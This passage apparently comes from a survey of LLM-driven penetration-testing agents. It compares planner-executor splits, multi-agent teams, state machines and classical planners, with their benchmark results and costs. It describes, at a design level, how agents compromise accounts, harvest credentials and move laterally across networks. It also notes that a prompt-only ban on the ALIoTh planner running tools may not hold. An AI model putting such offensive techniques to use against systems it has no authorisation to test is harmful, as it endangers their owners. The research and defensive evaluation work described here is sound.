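3. The executor receives only that task and its context. It writes one or more commands, reads the results and continues for up to ten rounds.
4. The executor returns a summary and the full record of its commands. The framework then clears the executor's memory.

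The executor starts afresh each time, so everything worth keeping has to be in the tree. This lets a user resume an interrupted test by loading a saved tree.

Happe and Cito used o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, as the planner and the cheaper GPT-4o as the executor. In early trials they also let GPT-4o update the tree, but the agent then failed to carry out multi-step attacks.

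The researchers ran Cochise on GOAD six times in January 2025, for two hours each time and without human help. They gave it a list of likely user names and some advice on the syntax of particular tools. Each run compromised one to three user accounts (1.8 on average), and the six runs together compromised five different accounts. Runs ended with an average of 6.5 promising leads that the agent had not yet followed up. These results are counts of accounts, so they are not comparable with scores based on how many of GOAD's five hosts an agent compromised.

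Happe and Cito stopped after six runs because two in a row had produced no new accounts or leads. They take this as a sign that the results had converged, though two such runs are weak evidence that a seventh would have produced nothing new.

The average run cost $23.16, and about 94% of the spending went on the planner. Happe and Cito give an average of $17.47 per compromised account, the mean of the six runs' separate figures. Dividing the total cost by all 11 compromises gives $12.63, and dividing it by the five distinct accounts gives $27.79. Higher spending did not bring more success. The two most expensive runs, at $35.68 and $32.93, compromised one account each, while the cheapest, at $9.30, compromised two.

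Cochise also searched files in shared folders for login details and recognised a password inside a script. A conventional scanner might list the same file, but a person would normally have to read it and use what it contained in the next attack. Professional testers had described this kind of search to Happe and Cito as tedious but promising.

### Repairing a command and changing the plan

When a step fails, either the command or the idea behind it may be wrong. Depending on the feedback, the executor tries to correct the command for the same sub-task, or the planner adds, drops or postpones a sub-task.

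Cochise's executor handles most repairs itself. GPT-4o often gave one directory-search tool the wrong option, which happened to make the tool print its help page, and the executor used that page to correct the command. It also installed missing programs. These repairs explain how every run compromised an account even though over a third of the commands were invalid. They add little expense, because the executor accounts for only about 6% of the total cost.

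However, repair depends on a useful error message. Many security tools report a network fault when the login details are wrong, so the executor may try to fix a working connection. If it cannot solve the problem, it reports back to the planner, whose stronger model can often suggest a remedy as the next task but costs much more to run.

The planner can change the plan after a success or a failure. When Cochise obtained a new user's password, the planner sometimes added a task to repeat an earlier step with that password. When an account became locked after too many attempts, the planner usually scheduled another try for later. The executor could not have made either change because it has access only to its current task.

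In HackSynth, both kinds of feedback pass through the same summary, and one model call has to decide whether to fix the command or give up the idea. It sometimes chose badly. For example, after decoding a piece of text without getting a useful result, the agent might keep running valid decoding commands, assuming the text had several layers, instead of giving up the idea.

### Where the split breaks down

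Separating the planner from the executor creates two handovers, and information can go missing at either one.

If the executor makes a typing error, fails to log in to a service and reports only that the login failed, the planner cannot distinguish a wrong password from a faulty command or a service that was down. The service still looks promising in the task tree, so the planner issues nearly the same task again. The executor has no memory of the first attempt and may well repeat the error. To break this cycle, the report would have to include what the executor tried and why it failed.

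Cochise's planner got stuck on at least one lead in each of the six runs. It receives the full output, so short reports can't be the main reason for its repetition. Happe and Cito define getting stuck as issuing the same task for an extended period, such as more than five times in a row. The planner kept trying to crack strong passwords, for instance, or to decrypt a file with home-made programs. These attempts might eventually have succeeded, but they used up much of a two-hour test. The planner therefore needs a reason to stop as well as the full output. Happe and Cito suggest limiting how many consecutive rounds it can spend on one lead before it has to try another.

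The loss they document most clearly happens in the other direction, from planner to executor. In one example, the executor obtained a user's password hash, a scrambled form of the password that an attacker can try to crack. The planner then told the executor to crack it but left the hash out of the context. In such cases the executor usually searched the workstation for a saved copy or tried to capture the hash again, which cost extra money when it worked and wasted the task when it didn't.

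Clearing the executor's memory causes a similar problem. After the executor works out a tool's syntax, it returns its results but doesn't retain the syntax, so it has to work it out again in the next task. A shared store of facts would help with both problems, but Happe and Cito point out that it would complicate running commands in parallel, and that a saved tree would no longer be enough to resume a test.

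HackSynth's summaries can also pass on false information. When the agent scanned an invented address, the summariser recorded the result, and the next steps focused on the false target.

### A person as the planner

AutoPenBench can be used to estimate how much agents might gain from better planning. In 2024, Gioacchini and colleagues compared two GPT-4o agents on its 33 tasks. One of them, the autonomous agent, makes three model calls per step to summarise the history, reason about what to do, and turn that reasoning into an action. The researchers separated the last two because the model's actions often did not follow from its reasoning when it wrote both in a single call.

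In the assisted version, a person acts as the planner and the agent as the executor. The person divides the goal into sub-tasks and gives them to the agent one at a time. The agent works on each sub-task on its own, decides when it has finished and writes a report, which the person reads before choosing the next sub-task.

The autonomous agent solved seven of the 33 tasks (21%) and the assisted agent solved 21 (64%). On the 22 teaching exercises, assistance raised the number from six to 13. On the 11 real vulnerabilities, it raised it from one to eight. The success rates for each stage show where the two agents parted:

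| Stage completed | Autonomous agent (of 11) | Assisted agent (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the target | 11 | 11 |
| Identifying the application | 6 | 11 |
| Selecting the right exploit | 5 | 11 |
| Using it successfully | 2 | 9 |
| Reading the flag | 1 | 9 |
| Submitting the flag | 1 | 8 |

The autonomous agent failed on five targets at the second stage, where it tended to rely on the scanner's description of a service instead of examining the application. An operator can prevent this by telling it to keep looking. The agent failed on three more targets because it did not configure the exploit correctly. The operator could help here too, by correcting mistakes as well as planning. In one of the paper's sample instructions, the operator tells the agent that it has made a mistake and should correct it.

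The gap of 14 tasks is probably larger than it would be in a real test. In a 2025 version of the paper, Gioacchini and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison assumes a tester who already knows the vulnerabilities. Such a tester can choose the right sub-task every time and recognise a dead end immediately, while a tester facing a new system has to work these things out.

The assisted agent had another advantage because the framework clears its memory after every sub-task and keeps only the report, while the autonomous agent's record keeps growing. Gioacchini and colleagues credit some of the improvement to this clearing. The experiment has no autonomous agent with the same memory treatment, so it can't separate the effect of the clearing from that of the assistance.

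Chance may also have affected individual results. The autonomous agent found the flaw in one of the harder exercises during the main test, but in only three of ten repeat runs, even at temperature zero.

Results varied widely by model, even on the easiest exercise. GPT-4o solved it in all five attempts and GPT-4 Turbo in two. GPT-4o-mini never solved it, mainly because it did not produce the output format the framework required. The 2025 version adds two DeepSeek models. V3 succeeded three times and R1 twice, and their failures were also mostly due to the format. The failures therefore partly reflect a poor fit between model and framework rather than weak hacking ability.

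Even with an operator who knew the answers, GPT-4o failed 12 of the 33 tasks. It solved only one of the four cryptography exercises. In one web exercise, it found the vulnerable input but kept trying the wrong type of attack. Better planning could have helped little on these tasks while the executor was unable to carry out the plan.

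## Teams of specialised agents

Some frameworks go beyond a planner and an executor by using separate agents for reconnaissance, vulnerability research, exploitation or checking results.

### Reasons for dividing a test

The main reason to divide the work among specialised agents is to keep each context short, as in PentestGPT. Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran two open Llama models five times on each of AutoPenBench's 22 teaching exercises before designing their framework, VulnBot. Lost context caused 86 of the 203 failures they recorded (42%), more than any other problem.

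Specialists can also have narrower instructions and fewer tools than a single agent, which needs guidance for every stage of the test and a description of every tool it might use. In *ALIoTh*, Pironti, Arena and colleagues (2026) argue that giving one agent such broad duties often makes it perform worse, though they have not yet tested this. They add that separate agents leave separate logs, which makes it easier to find a misbehaving agent.

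Finally, several agents can work in parallel. This saves time only when their tasks are independent, because an agent can't log in with a password that another agent hasn't found yet.

Much of the expected benefit of a team comes from dividing the context among its agents, which Cochise already does with only two. A fair test would therefore compare the team with a single agent that has the same model, tools and memory management.

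### Fixed order and supervision

Peng and colleagues distinguish fixed-order teams, in which the developers decide in advance which agent acts when, from supervised teams, in which one agent reads the results and chooses which agent acts next. PTfusion, for example, has a master agent that sends each task to either a reconnaissance agent or an attack agent. AutoPentest has a planner that writes the tasks and a separate supervisor that assigns them to specialised workers. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (2026) describes a variant called BreachSeek, which checks the evidence from its reconnaissance agents before deciding on an exploit.

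A fixed order makes the model's behaviour more stable because it leaves fewer decisions to get wrong, but it makes returning from attack to reconnaissance difficult unless developers build in a way to do so. A supervisor can return to reconnaissance whenever a new finding calls for it. However, it has to follow the whole test, so its context keeps growing, and one false conclusion can misdirect every worker.

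### PentestAgent

PentestAgent has four agents that work in a fixed order:

1. The reconnaissance agent scans the target, reads the output and chooses the next scan until it has finished. It then saves a summary in a database.
2. The search agent takes the list of services from that database and searches the web twice, first for vulnerabilities in those services and then for published exploit code. It summarises the results and files them by service and vulnerability.
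3. The planning agent compares these results with the exact version of each service and ranks the exploits that might work.
4. The execution agent tries the exploits in that order. It works out what information each one needs, looks it up in the database, runs the exploit and tries to correct any errors.

The database lets the execution agent look up facts that the search and planning agents never used, but not anything the reconnaissance agent left out of its summary.

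*PentestAgent* reports tests on 67 targets, 50 easy, 11 medium and six hard, from VulHub, a collection of ready-made vulnerable applications (not to be confused with VulnHub). The framework succeeded on 74.2% with GPT-4 and 60.6% with GPT-3.5. These percentages correspond to 49 and 40 successes out of 66, so one target seems to be missing from the count.

The researchers take the modest gap between the models as a sign that the framework does not depend heavily on the model's own knowledge. But three quarters of the targets were easy, and GPT-3.5 solved none of the hard ones.

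Even GPT-4 correctly identified the application on only half of the hard targets. The reconnaissance agent sometimes recognised the web server but missed a vulnerable component running on it. When the agents run in a fixed order, such an omission affects every later step, because the search agent looks for weaknesses only in the services on its list.

The researchers also compared PentestAgent with PentestGPT, using GPT-3.5 for both. On 11 Hack The Box machines, nine of them easy, PentestAgent completed every stage on six and PentestGPT on two. Success required initial access but not administrator rights. On ten of the VulHub targets, PentestAgent completed the exploitation stage on seven and PentestGPT on three.

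These differences can't be attributed to the use of several agents. PentestAgent searched the web and corrected its own errors, while PentestGPT depended on student operators. The student who handled the VulHub targets had little testing experience. The researchers blocked VulHub's own repository, but PentestAgent's web searches may still have found solutions published on other sites. Their ablation changes only the underlying model, so it can't show whether four agents do better than one agent with the same search functions and databases.

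### VulnBot's phases and task graph

VulnBot also works through its phases in a fixed order, but has three of them. Reconnaissance finds the target's services, scanning looks for vulnerabilities in them, and exploitation tries to gain access and then higher privileges. Kong and colleagues started with a five-phase process but found that it often lost information, so they cut it to three.

Each phase has its own role description and tools, and works as follows:

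1. The planner writes a list of tasks and states which tasks each one depends on.
2. It chooses the next task and works out the details.
3. A generator turns the task into a command, and the framework runs it. If the output is longer than 8,000 characters, a model extracts the important parts.
4. The planner judges whether the task succeeded and revises the plan.
5. At the end of the phase, a summariser describes the findings of the successful tasks for the next phase. It also records what access VulnBot has gained so far, so that the next phase can continue from there.

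The plan takes the form of a task graph,

$$G = (V, E),$$

where *V* is the set of tasks and *E* is the set of dependencies. An edge from task *u* to task *v* means that *u* must come before *v*. The graph has no cycles, since two tasks that each waited for the other could never start. Each task also has fields for its instruction, command, result and status.

A task may start once every task it depends on has succeeded:

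$$\text{Ready} = \{v \in V : v \text{ is unfinished and every } u \text{ with } (u,v) \in E \text{ has succeeded}\}.$$

Consider a plan with five tasks. Task A finds the services on a machine, and B and C each examine one of them. D uses the result of B, and E needs the results of C and D. The edges of the plan's graph are A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E and D→E. Suppose B fails and the planner replaces it with a new task, F.

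| Event | Succeeded so far | May start | Must wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan begins | None | A | B, C, D, E |
| A succeeds | A | B, C | D, E |
| C succeeds and B fails | A, C | None | D, E |
| The planner replaces B with F | A, C | F | D, E |
| F succeeds | A, C, F | D | E |

B's failure blocks D directly and E indirectly, but it doesn't undo C. A task tree can't fully represent this plan because E would need two parents.

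When VulnBot replans, the planner writes a new task list and the framework merges it with the old one. Completed tasks stay in the plan even if the new list omits them. If the new list repeats a completed task, the framework updates its place and dependencies without creating it again. Unfinished tasks are dropped unless the new list includes them, so an omission can remove a line of attack from the plan. For example, if tasks D and E are unfinished and D must now wait for task F, the planner has to list D and E again and make D depend on F.

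### VulnBot's results

Kong and colleagues ran VulnBot on AutoPenBench's 33 tasks, five times each, with a limit of five steps per phase. With Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, it solved ten tasks (30.3%). The model alone solved three, as did a version of PentestGPT that the researchers had modified to run without human help.

The 30.3% evidently counts a task as solved if any of its five runs succeeded, because only 19 of the 165 runs (11.5%) did, compared with 4.2% for the model alone. With the smaller Llama 3.3 70B, VulnBot solved six tasks and the model alone solved two, but their numbers of successful runs were closer, at 13 and 10.

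The paper also compares the ten tasks VulnBot solved with the seven GPT-4o solved in AutoPenBench's original test. GPT-4o was allowed 30 or 60 steps per task and VulnBot only 15, but VulnBot had five attempts. Because of these differences, the comparison is weak evidence of how much the team of agents helped.

The stages at which the runs failed are more informative:

| Outcome of the run | Llama 3.1 405B alone | VulnBot with Llama 3.1 405B |
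|---|---|---|
| Failed in reconnaissance | 71 | 9 |
| Failed in scanning | 47 | 32 |
| Failed in exploitation | 40 | 105 |
| Finished the task | 7 | 19 |

VulnBot reached exploitation in 124 runs and succeeded in 19 (15%), while the model alone reached it in 47 runs and succeeded in seven (also 15%). The framework's whole gain thus came from getting more runs through the early stages. It may still have helped somewhat with exploitation, since the additional runs probably involved harder tasks.

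The ablation used AutoPenBench's 11 real-vulnerability tasks. The full version completed 55 sub-tasks and solved three tasks. Removing the separate roles reduced the sub-tasks completed to 32, removing the task graph to 37, and removing the summariser to 27. None of the reduced versions solved a task. The model alone had completed 29 sub-tasks in the main test.

Removing any one part therefore removed most of VulnBot's advantage. But as with PentestGPT's modules, taking a part out of a system designed around it can reduce performance by more than the part adds. Without the summariser, findings no longer pass from one phase to the next, a problem that a single agent avoids by keeping its own record. The version without roles is closer to a test of the team, but the evidence is weak because the full system solved only three tasks.

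Kong and colleagues also tested VulnBot on six VulnHub machines and reported the best of five runs on each. With Llama 3.1 405B, VulnBot completed an average of 37% of the sub-tasks per machine, compared with 14% for the model alone. DeepSeek V3, another open model, averaged 37% alone and 47% with VulnBot. Switching from Llama to DeepSeek therefore raised the score as much as adding VulnBot to Llama did.

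Later work combines changes to the framework with changes to the model. *xOffense* (2025) describes a framework with a team and task graph similar to VulnBot's, but its developers also trained the underlying model on examples of penetration-testing reasoning, so any improvement over VulnBot could come from the training.

### MAPTA and the validation of findings

*Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web* (David and Gervais, 2025) presents MAPTA, a supervised team of agents for testing web applications. The team has a coordinator, one or more sandbox agents and a validation agent.

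MAPTA's coordinator forms hypotheses about possible weaknesses. It can test them itself or delegate the work to sandbox agents, which run commands and code in an isolated environment. When a weakness looks exploitable, the coordinator assembles a proof of concept, a small demonstration of the attack. The validation agent runs it and reports whether it worked, with evidence such as data it could read. The penetration test ends when the validation agent confirms a finding or MAPTA reaches a limit on cost, time or tool calls.

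Each sandbox agent has its own context, but all the agents on a job share one container, the isolated system in which they run their tools. A worker can use files or login sessions that another worker left there, so the coordinator doesn't have to copy everything into its messages. This reduces the information lost at handovers, though an agent still has to find a useful file or be told about it.

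MAPTA's best-known result is solving 80 of the 104 XBOW challenges (76.9%) with GPT-5, at a total cost of $21.38. For this test, David and Gervais ran the coordinator without the other agents, because they considered a single agent appropriate for such small applications. They did not need the validation agent, since capturing the flag already proved success.

Other papers have missed this, including *Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026). Dhakal and colleagues ran the coding agent Codex with GPT-5 on the same benchmark, and it averaged 67.3% over two runs, 9.6 points below MAPTA. They attribute the gap to MAPTA's architecture and list multi-agent roles among its components. But only one MAPTA agent was at work, so multi-agent roles cannot explain the gap. Possible causes include MAPTA's prompts, tools and settings. David and Gervais used high-effort configurations,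 while Dhakal and colleagues set GPT-5 to medium effort and stopped each attempt at $0.75.

*AWE* (2026) compares its 51.9% on the benchmark with MAPTA's 76.9% and describes MAPTA as a multi-agent system. AWE used Claude Sonnet 4, so the two systems differ in model as well as framework.

David and Gervais ran the full team on ten open-source web applications and gave it access to the source code. The team found 19 vulnerabilities in six of the applications, and the researchers rated 14 of them as high or critical severity. The average assessment took 51 minutes and cost $3.67. Because these were real applications, the findings are better evidence of practical value than flags captured in practice targets. The number of vulnerabilities the team missed is unknown, and the researchers did not run the coordinator alone on the same applications.

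For most applications, the sandbox agents processed far more text than the coordinator, up to 7.3 million tokens. In the most expensive assessment, however, the coordinator processed about 4 million tokens and the sandbox agents only about 0.6 million, so delegation did little to reduce the load on the coordinator's context.

Validation should reduce false alarms, but it can also reject a real flaw if the agent fails to reproduce it, as David and Gervais acknowledge. They don't measure how often either happens.

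*MazeRunner* (2026) gives a rough idea of the value of a checking agent. Its framework has a strategist, an executor and a reviewer, with a separate store for tasks and clues. In an ablation with GPT-5.2, removing the reviewer cut the share of completed sub-tasks from 73.5% to 51.5% and increased token use by over 80%. Removing the store cut completion to 58.8%. But the ablation covered only five targets, all of which the full framework had already entered. This selection favours the full framework, because it excludes any target that only a reduced version might have entered.

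### ALIoTh and connected devices

ALIoTh uses a supervised team of agents to test the Internet of Things, meaning connected devices such as cameras, smart plugs and industrial sensors. These devices use many different protocols, and a weakness in one may give an attacker access to another. The framework divides the work according to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' techniques by purpose, and gives each phase its own executor.

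The client first supplies a list of devices with their models and software versions. A retriever agent searches public sources for information about them and adds what it finds to the executors' knowledge bases. The planner then assigns tasks to the executors, which record their results on a shared board that every agent can read. If an attack on one device fails, the planner can switch to another device or use something the team has learned elsewhere, such as a shared password.

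Pironti and colleagues say the planner is strictly forbidden to run tools, but they also list command execution among the capabilities all agents share. If the ban exists only in the planner's prompt, the model could still run commands.

They describe the planner's choice with a formula. In simplified form, it chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

$$P(\text{success}) \times I(a) - \lambda R(a),$$

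where *I* is the impact of the action, *R* is its operational risk, and *λ* is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much risk matters. The impact is the vulnerability's score on CVSS, a standard severity scale that runs from 0 to 10.

The paper does not specify a scale for risk, but gives the likelihood of disrupting a service as an example. If risk is a probability, the penalty can never exceed 1, while the first term can reach 10. With *λ* at 1, the most cautious setting, an action with a 50% chance of success, an impact of 8 and a 90% risk of disruption scores 0.5 × 8 − 0.9 = 3.1. A harmless action with a 60% chance of success and an impact of 5 scores 3.0, so the planner would choose the action that will probably disrupt the device. The formula therefore needs a larger penalty to protect fragile equipment. The paper also doesn't explain how the planner would estimate the chance of success.

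ALIoTh has other safeguards that don't depend on this formula. A person decides on high-impact operations, such as changing a device's firmware, and a separate check stops actions that might put critical devices out of service.

The researchers have not yet reported any results for ALIoTh. They plan to test it on a small home network with a camera, a smart plug and a gateway that relays messages between devices, all with known vulnerabilities. They will measure success, token use and the time taken to gain different levels of access. The published plan does not include a single-agent version for comparison.

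### The costs of a team

Every additional agent adds model calls and another handover. *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* (David and Gervais, 2026) later compared team layouts on 20 targets. Independent agents validated the largest share of vulnerabilities, while a single agent had the lowest cost per validated finding.

Peng and colleagues searched the source code and logs of several open-source frameworks for the causes of wasted effort. In sub-agent-autopt, the executor's failure reports were uninformative, which led the planner to repeat tasks. CHYing passed information between agents in templated text, which tended to lose important details and the connections between those details. A shared record can reduce this problem, and LuaN1aoAgent keeps one as graphs.

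Unclear roles caused other failures. H-Pentest has one planner for overall strategy, another for adjustments during the test and a third for improving attacks. All three could advise the executor at the same stage, and their advice sometimes conflicted. CHYing, by contrast, rarely used its second executor. Its planner usually proposed two approaches, but the main agent often took the one with the higher confidence rating, so the alternative added overhead but little exploration.

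Repeated advice can clutter an agent's context, even when the advice is good. In Cruiser, a reviewing agent suggested the next four steps each time, but the executor usually followed only the first. The reviewer then suggested another four, and the context filled with similar plans.

In VulnBot, errors pass down a fixed chain of phases. If reconnaissance misses a service, the scanning phase is unlikely to check it for vulnerabilities, and the exploitation phase lacks the information it needs. Peng and colleagues consider this dependence a major reason for VulnBot's poor results in their tests. Replanning can't easily correct the omission, because it changes only the tasks within the current phase. A supervisor could send an agent back to reconnaissance, but only if it recognised that the attack was failing for lack of information.

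## State machines and classical planners that constrain the model

In most frameworks, the language model writes and updates the plan itself, whether as a summary, a task tree or a graph of dependent tasks like VulnBot's. At every update, it may drop an open lead or record a success that never happened. Some designers have therefore moved part of the planning into ordinary code, which gives the same output for the same input.

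### How plans drift

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*, studied how Claude Code, a general coding agent, ran penetration tests. After finding a vulnerable application, it might search one exploit collection, switch to another, download a script, then abandon the script to attack something else. It scanned every port in one session and only the thousand most common in another. *Staying on the Attack Path* (2026) calls such problems context forgetting and intent drift. Its framework, Intentest, stores facts and intentions in a graph whose existing entries cannot change, so later mistakes can't overwrite them.

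A simpler remedy is to give the model a fixed set of options. Nakano and colleagues replaced the tree that the model writes in PentestGPT with one built in advance from MITRE ATT&CK. On their ten machines, the fixed tree raised the share of completed sub-tasks from below 17% to 71.8% with Llama 3 8B and 72.8% with Gemini 1.5. GPT-4, which had performed well with its own tree, gained only about three percentage points. The fixed tree also cut the number of model queries by 55.9% overall.

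### AutoPT's state machine

A finite state machine is a program that is always in one of a fixed set of states and follows rules for moving between them. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AutoPT*, use one with five working states to test web applications:

1. In the scanning state, a model runs a vulnerability scanner on the target.
2. In the selection state, a rule turns the scanner's report into a list of candidate vulnerabilities. It picks one, favouring those that are serious and easy to exploit, and removes it from the list.
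3. In the reconnaissance state, a model searches the web for information about that vulnerability.
4. In the exploitation state, a model tries to exploit it, using a command line and a browser.
5. In the checking state, a rule searches the output for a string that appears only if the attack worked.

The next state depends only on the current state *s* and its output *o*:

$$s_{t+1} = \delta(s_t, o_t),$$

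where *δ* is the table of rules. Each model has its own observe-think-act loop with a step limit. It receives the goal and the previous state's output, but not the whole history.

If the checking rule doesn't find the string, AutoPT goes back to exploitation. After a set number of failures, it returns to selection and takes the next candidate. When the list is empty, the test ends in failure. *RefPentester* (2025) describes a stricter machine with seven stages, which ends the whole test after five iterations without a change of stage.

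AutoPT uses rules, rather than the model, to decide when to move on from a failed exploit and when to give up. The rules address two problems that Wu and colleagues saw in plain agents. When an exploit returned an error, the agents kept adjusting its details, while even junior testers would move on after one or two failures. At other times the agents gave up too soon, which was a factor in 57 of the 90 failed runs of a plain loop with GPT-4o-mini.

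AutoPT was tested on 20 known vulnerabilities from VulHub, with five runs each. With GPT-4o-mini, it succeeded in 37 of the 100 runs. Judging by the number of failures the paper lists, the plain loop succeeded in about ten and a loop with a PentestGPT-style task tree in about three. With GPT-4o, AutoPT succeeded in 26 runs, the plain loop in 14 and the loop with a task tree in four. In these tests, the loop did worse when the model had to maintain a task tree.

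The abstract reports a rise from 22% to 41% with GPT-4o-mini, which doesn't match these counts. AutoPT averaged 41% across GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the ten vulnerabilities that take fewer than three steps to exploit, so the abstract's figures may cover only those. It averaged 22% on the ten harder ones.

GPT-4o-mini had more successful runs than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o solved ten of the 20 vulnerabilities at least once, compared with eight for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 all failed on the same nine in every run.

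AutoPT was also cheaper and faster. All 100 runs with GPT-4o-mini cost $0.99 in total and took 4.5 hours, compared with $3.49 and 8.8 hours for the plain loop. AutoPT cost about 3 cents per success, and the plain loop about 35 cents.

The design has two weaknesses outside the laboratory. The checking rule needs a string, specified in advance, that a successful attack will print, and a client's system offers no such string. AutoPT also takes its candidates only from the scanner, so it never attempts a flaw the scanner missed. Wu and colleagues did not test the system with individual states or rules removed, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from shorter contexts and how much from preventing the model from quitting.

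### Preconditions and effects

A state machine controls the order of the stages but not the individual actions within them. Classical planning, a branch of AI much older than language models, describes each action separately. The planner represents the situation as a set of facts *S*. Every action *a* has preconditions, which are facts that must already hold, and effects, which are facts it adds or deletes. The planner may use an action only if

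$$\text{pre}(a) \subseteq S,$$

and the action changes the situation to

$$S' = (S \setminus \text{del}(a)) \cup \text{add}(a).$$

The planner then searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the initial facts to the goal. If the descriptions are correct, each action in the plan will be possible when it is reached, and a complete search will find a valid plan whenever one exists.

A classical planner normally has to know all the relevant facts, and the effect of every action, before it starts. This requirement may not be met in a test from outside, which can start with only an address. It is realistic for privilege escalation, because the tester already has an account on the machine and can inspect its files and permissions. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* describes ChainReactor, a classical planner for privilege escalation that found 16 chains of steps on real cloud machines.

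### CHECKMATE

Wang and colleagues adapted classical planning to this uncertainty in their framework, CHECKMATE. It allows an action's effects to remain undetermined until the action has run. One round works as follows:

1. The planner checks whether the known facts already allow a path to the goal. If they do, CHECKMATE follows it.
2. If not, the planner lists every action whose preconditions hold, and a language model chooses one.
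3. The planner inserts the details, such as the address or the name of an exploit, into a prepared instruction. A coding agent carries it out.
4. Fixed rules translate structured output into facts, and a model translates the rest. The planner adds these facts to its record.

Suppose the library contains three actions. "Survey" needs an address and identifies the applications running there. "Look up" needs an application and searches for a published exploit. "Exploit" needs a matching exploit and, if it works, gives access, which is the goal.

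| Round | Known facts | Possible actions | Action taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Address | Survey | Survey | Applications P and Q |
| 2 | Address, P, Q | Look up P, look up Q | Look up P | Nothing found |
| 3 | Address, P, Q | Look up Q | Look up Q | Exploit for Q |
| 4 | Address, P, Q, exploit for Q | Exploit Q | Exploit Q | Access |

The model has a real choice only in round 2. It can't try to exploit P before finding an exploit, and when P turns out to be a dead end, it doesn't need to remember Q because the planner still lists the action for Q.

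The model can still introduce errors when it translates the output. If it misses Q in the first round, the planner will never list the two actions that depend on Q. The published algorithm only adds facts, so it never removes one that was false from the start or that stopped being true when a service crashed.

### How CHECKMATE performed

Wang and colleagues drew 120 targets at random from VulHub and disguised their names so that the models would not recognise them. They defined 11 milestones. The first is listing the open services, the fifth is running an exploit, and the seventh is opening an interactive session on the target. Later ones include gaining administrator rights, moving to another machine and obtaining private data. Most targets are single vulnerable applications, so the last few milestones may not be achievable.

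CHECKMATE reached the seventh milestone in 88% of its attempts. PentestGPT, PentestAgent and a framework called CAI rarely got past the fourth, but they ran on o4-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model. The comparison with Claude Code, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and was by far the strongest of the existing systems, is more useful. The researchers report that CHECKMATE improved on Claude Code's success rate by over 20%, but they don't say whether this means percent or percentage points.

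On 20 targets that both systems could solve, and with the same model, CHECKMATE cost $0.68 and took 7.75 minutes on average, less than half of Claude Code's cost and time. It was also more consistent, succeeding in all three runs of every task, while Claude Code failed at least once on about a quarter of them.

On one target, CHECKMATE took three steps and Claude Code took 26. CHECKMATE scanned the machine, confirmed the exact version of an application and ran a matching exploit. Claude Code's first scan failed for lack of permissions, which adding one word to the command would have fixed. Claude Code instead wrote its own scanning scripts, tried several ranges of ports, and later spent a long time on two less suitable exploits.

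The researchers also gave Claude Code two common aids, retrieval over a collection of security tools and a structured plan file that it updated after every command. They ran all four versions three times on 20 tasks:

| System | Median cost | Median time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | $1.43 | 12.7 |
| Claude Code with a structured plan | $1.11 | 10.6 |
| Claude Code with retrieval | $0.86 | 11.8 |
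| CHECKMATE | $0.56 | 6.9 |

All four opened a session on the target, so this ablation is evidence of savings but not of a higher success rate. The planner's own contribution is also uncertain, because CHECKMATE has both a planner and a library of prepared commands that Claude Code lacks, and the researchers did not test the library without the planner. Retrieval alone, which also supplies knowledge about tools, achieved about two thirds of CHECKMATE's cost saving but little of its time saving.

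### Incalmo and high-level intentions

Incalmo leaves the planning to the model but not the details of execution. Singer, Lucas and colleagues (*Incalmo*, 2025) built it at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic for attacks that cross many machines. They first tested models with an ordinary command line. Depending on the model and the network, 47% to 90% of the tasks were irrelevant to the goal, and the models carried out another 6% to 41% incorrectly. Command output also filled the record quickly, and one command returned over 30,000 characters of file paths.

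In Incalmo, the model builds its plan from five tasks: scan a network, move to another machine, raise privileges, look for information on a machine, and copy data out. It writes short programs that combine these tasks, for example to scan every network it has found. Conventional software translates each task into commands. A database stores what the attack has revealed, and another service works out possible routes to a chosen machine. The model can query both, so it doesn't have to keep everything in its context.

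The test collection, MHBench, consists of 40 simulated company networks with 22 to 50 machines each. Singer and colleagues made five attempts at each network and counted it as a success if any attempt obtained at least one critical machine or file. With Claude Sonnet 4, Incalmo succeeded on 37 networks, compared with three for the same model given a command line and an expert-written prompt. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees.

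The generous scoring doesn't explain this gap, because Incalmo succeeded in all five attempts on 28 of the networks. But even with all five attempts combined, it obtained every critical asset on only nine networks. The model sometimes stopped after its first success, and in many runs it never queried the route service to find what else it could reach. The three complete failures were on networks that required scans from both outside and inside, and the model didn't seem to account for the possibility that the two could give different results.

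The ablations used ten of the networks and ten models. With the full system, each model succeeded on six to nine networks. When the models couldn't query the database and the route service, they succeeded on one to five fewer. When 19 low-level tasks replaced the five high-level ones, no model succeeded on any network. The 19 tasks mirrored the steps that Incalmo's own software uses, so the models kept largely the same abilities, but they failed because they had to choose and order so many small steps.

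Newer models depend less on this help. Schneier (2026), in *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities*, quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 can succeed on a minority of the networks using only standard tools. It obtained all the personal data in one of them, which simulates the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax.

### What the action library leaves out

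One objection to these designs is that they can do only what someone has described in advance. Anthropic partly concedes this in its account of Incalmo, saying that some of the tools were built with the test scenarios in mind and that real networks would require new ones.

Singer and colleagues reply that Incalmo can handle networks it has never encountered. Their data support this for layout, because an algorithm generated 30 of the 40 networks. But all of the vulnerabilities were already known, and one of the 19 low-level tasks exploits the same flaw that let the real attackers into Equifax. The 37 successes therefore show that a model can combine familiar techniques in new layouts, which is a large part of real attacks, but not that it could exploit a flaw missing from the library.

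Incalmo's creators also reply that developers can extend its library, for instance by having a language model carry out a task instead of fixed software. They tried this on three networks with Claude Sonnet 3.5. Incalmo still succeeded on all three when the model took over only the task of moving between machines, but on none when it took over all five tasks. The fixed software could already do each of these tasks, so the experiment shows that Incalmo accepts new components, but not that they extend what it can do.

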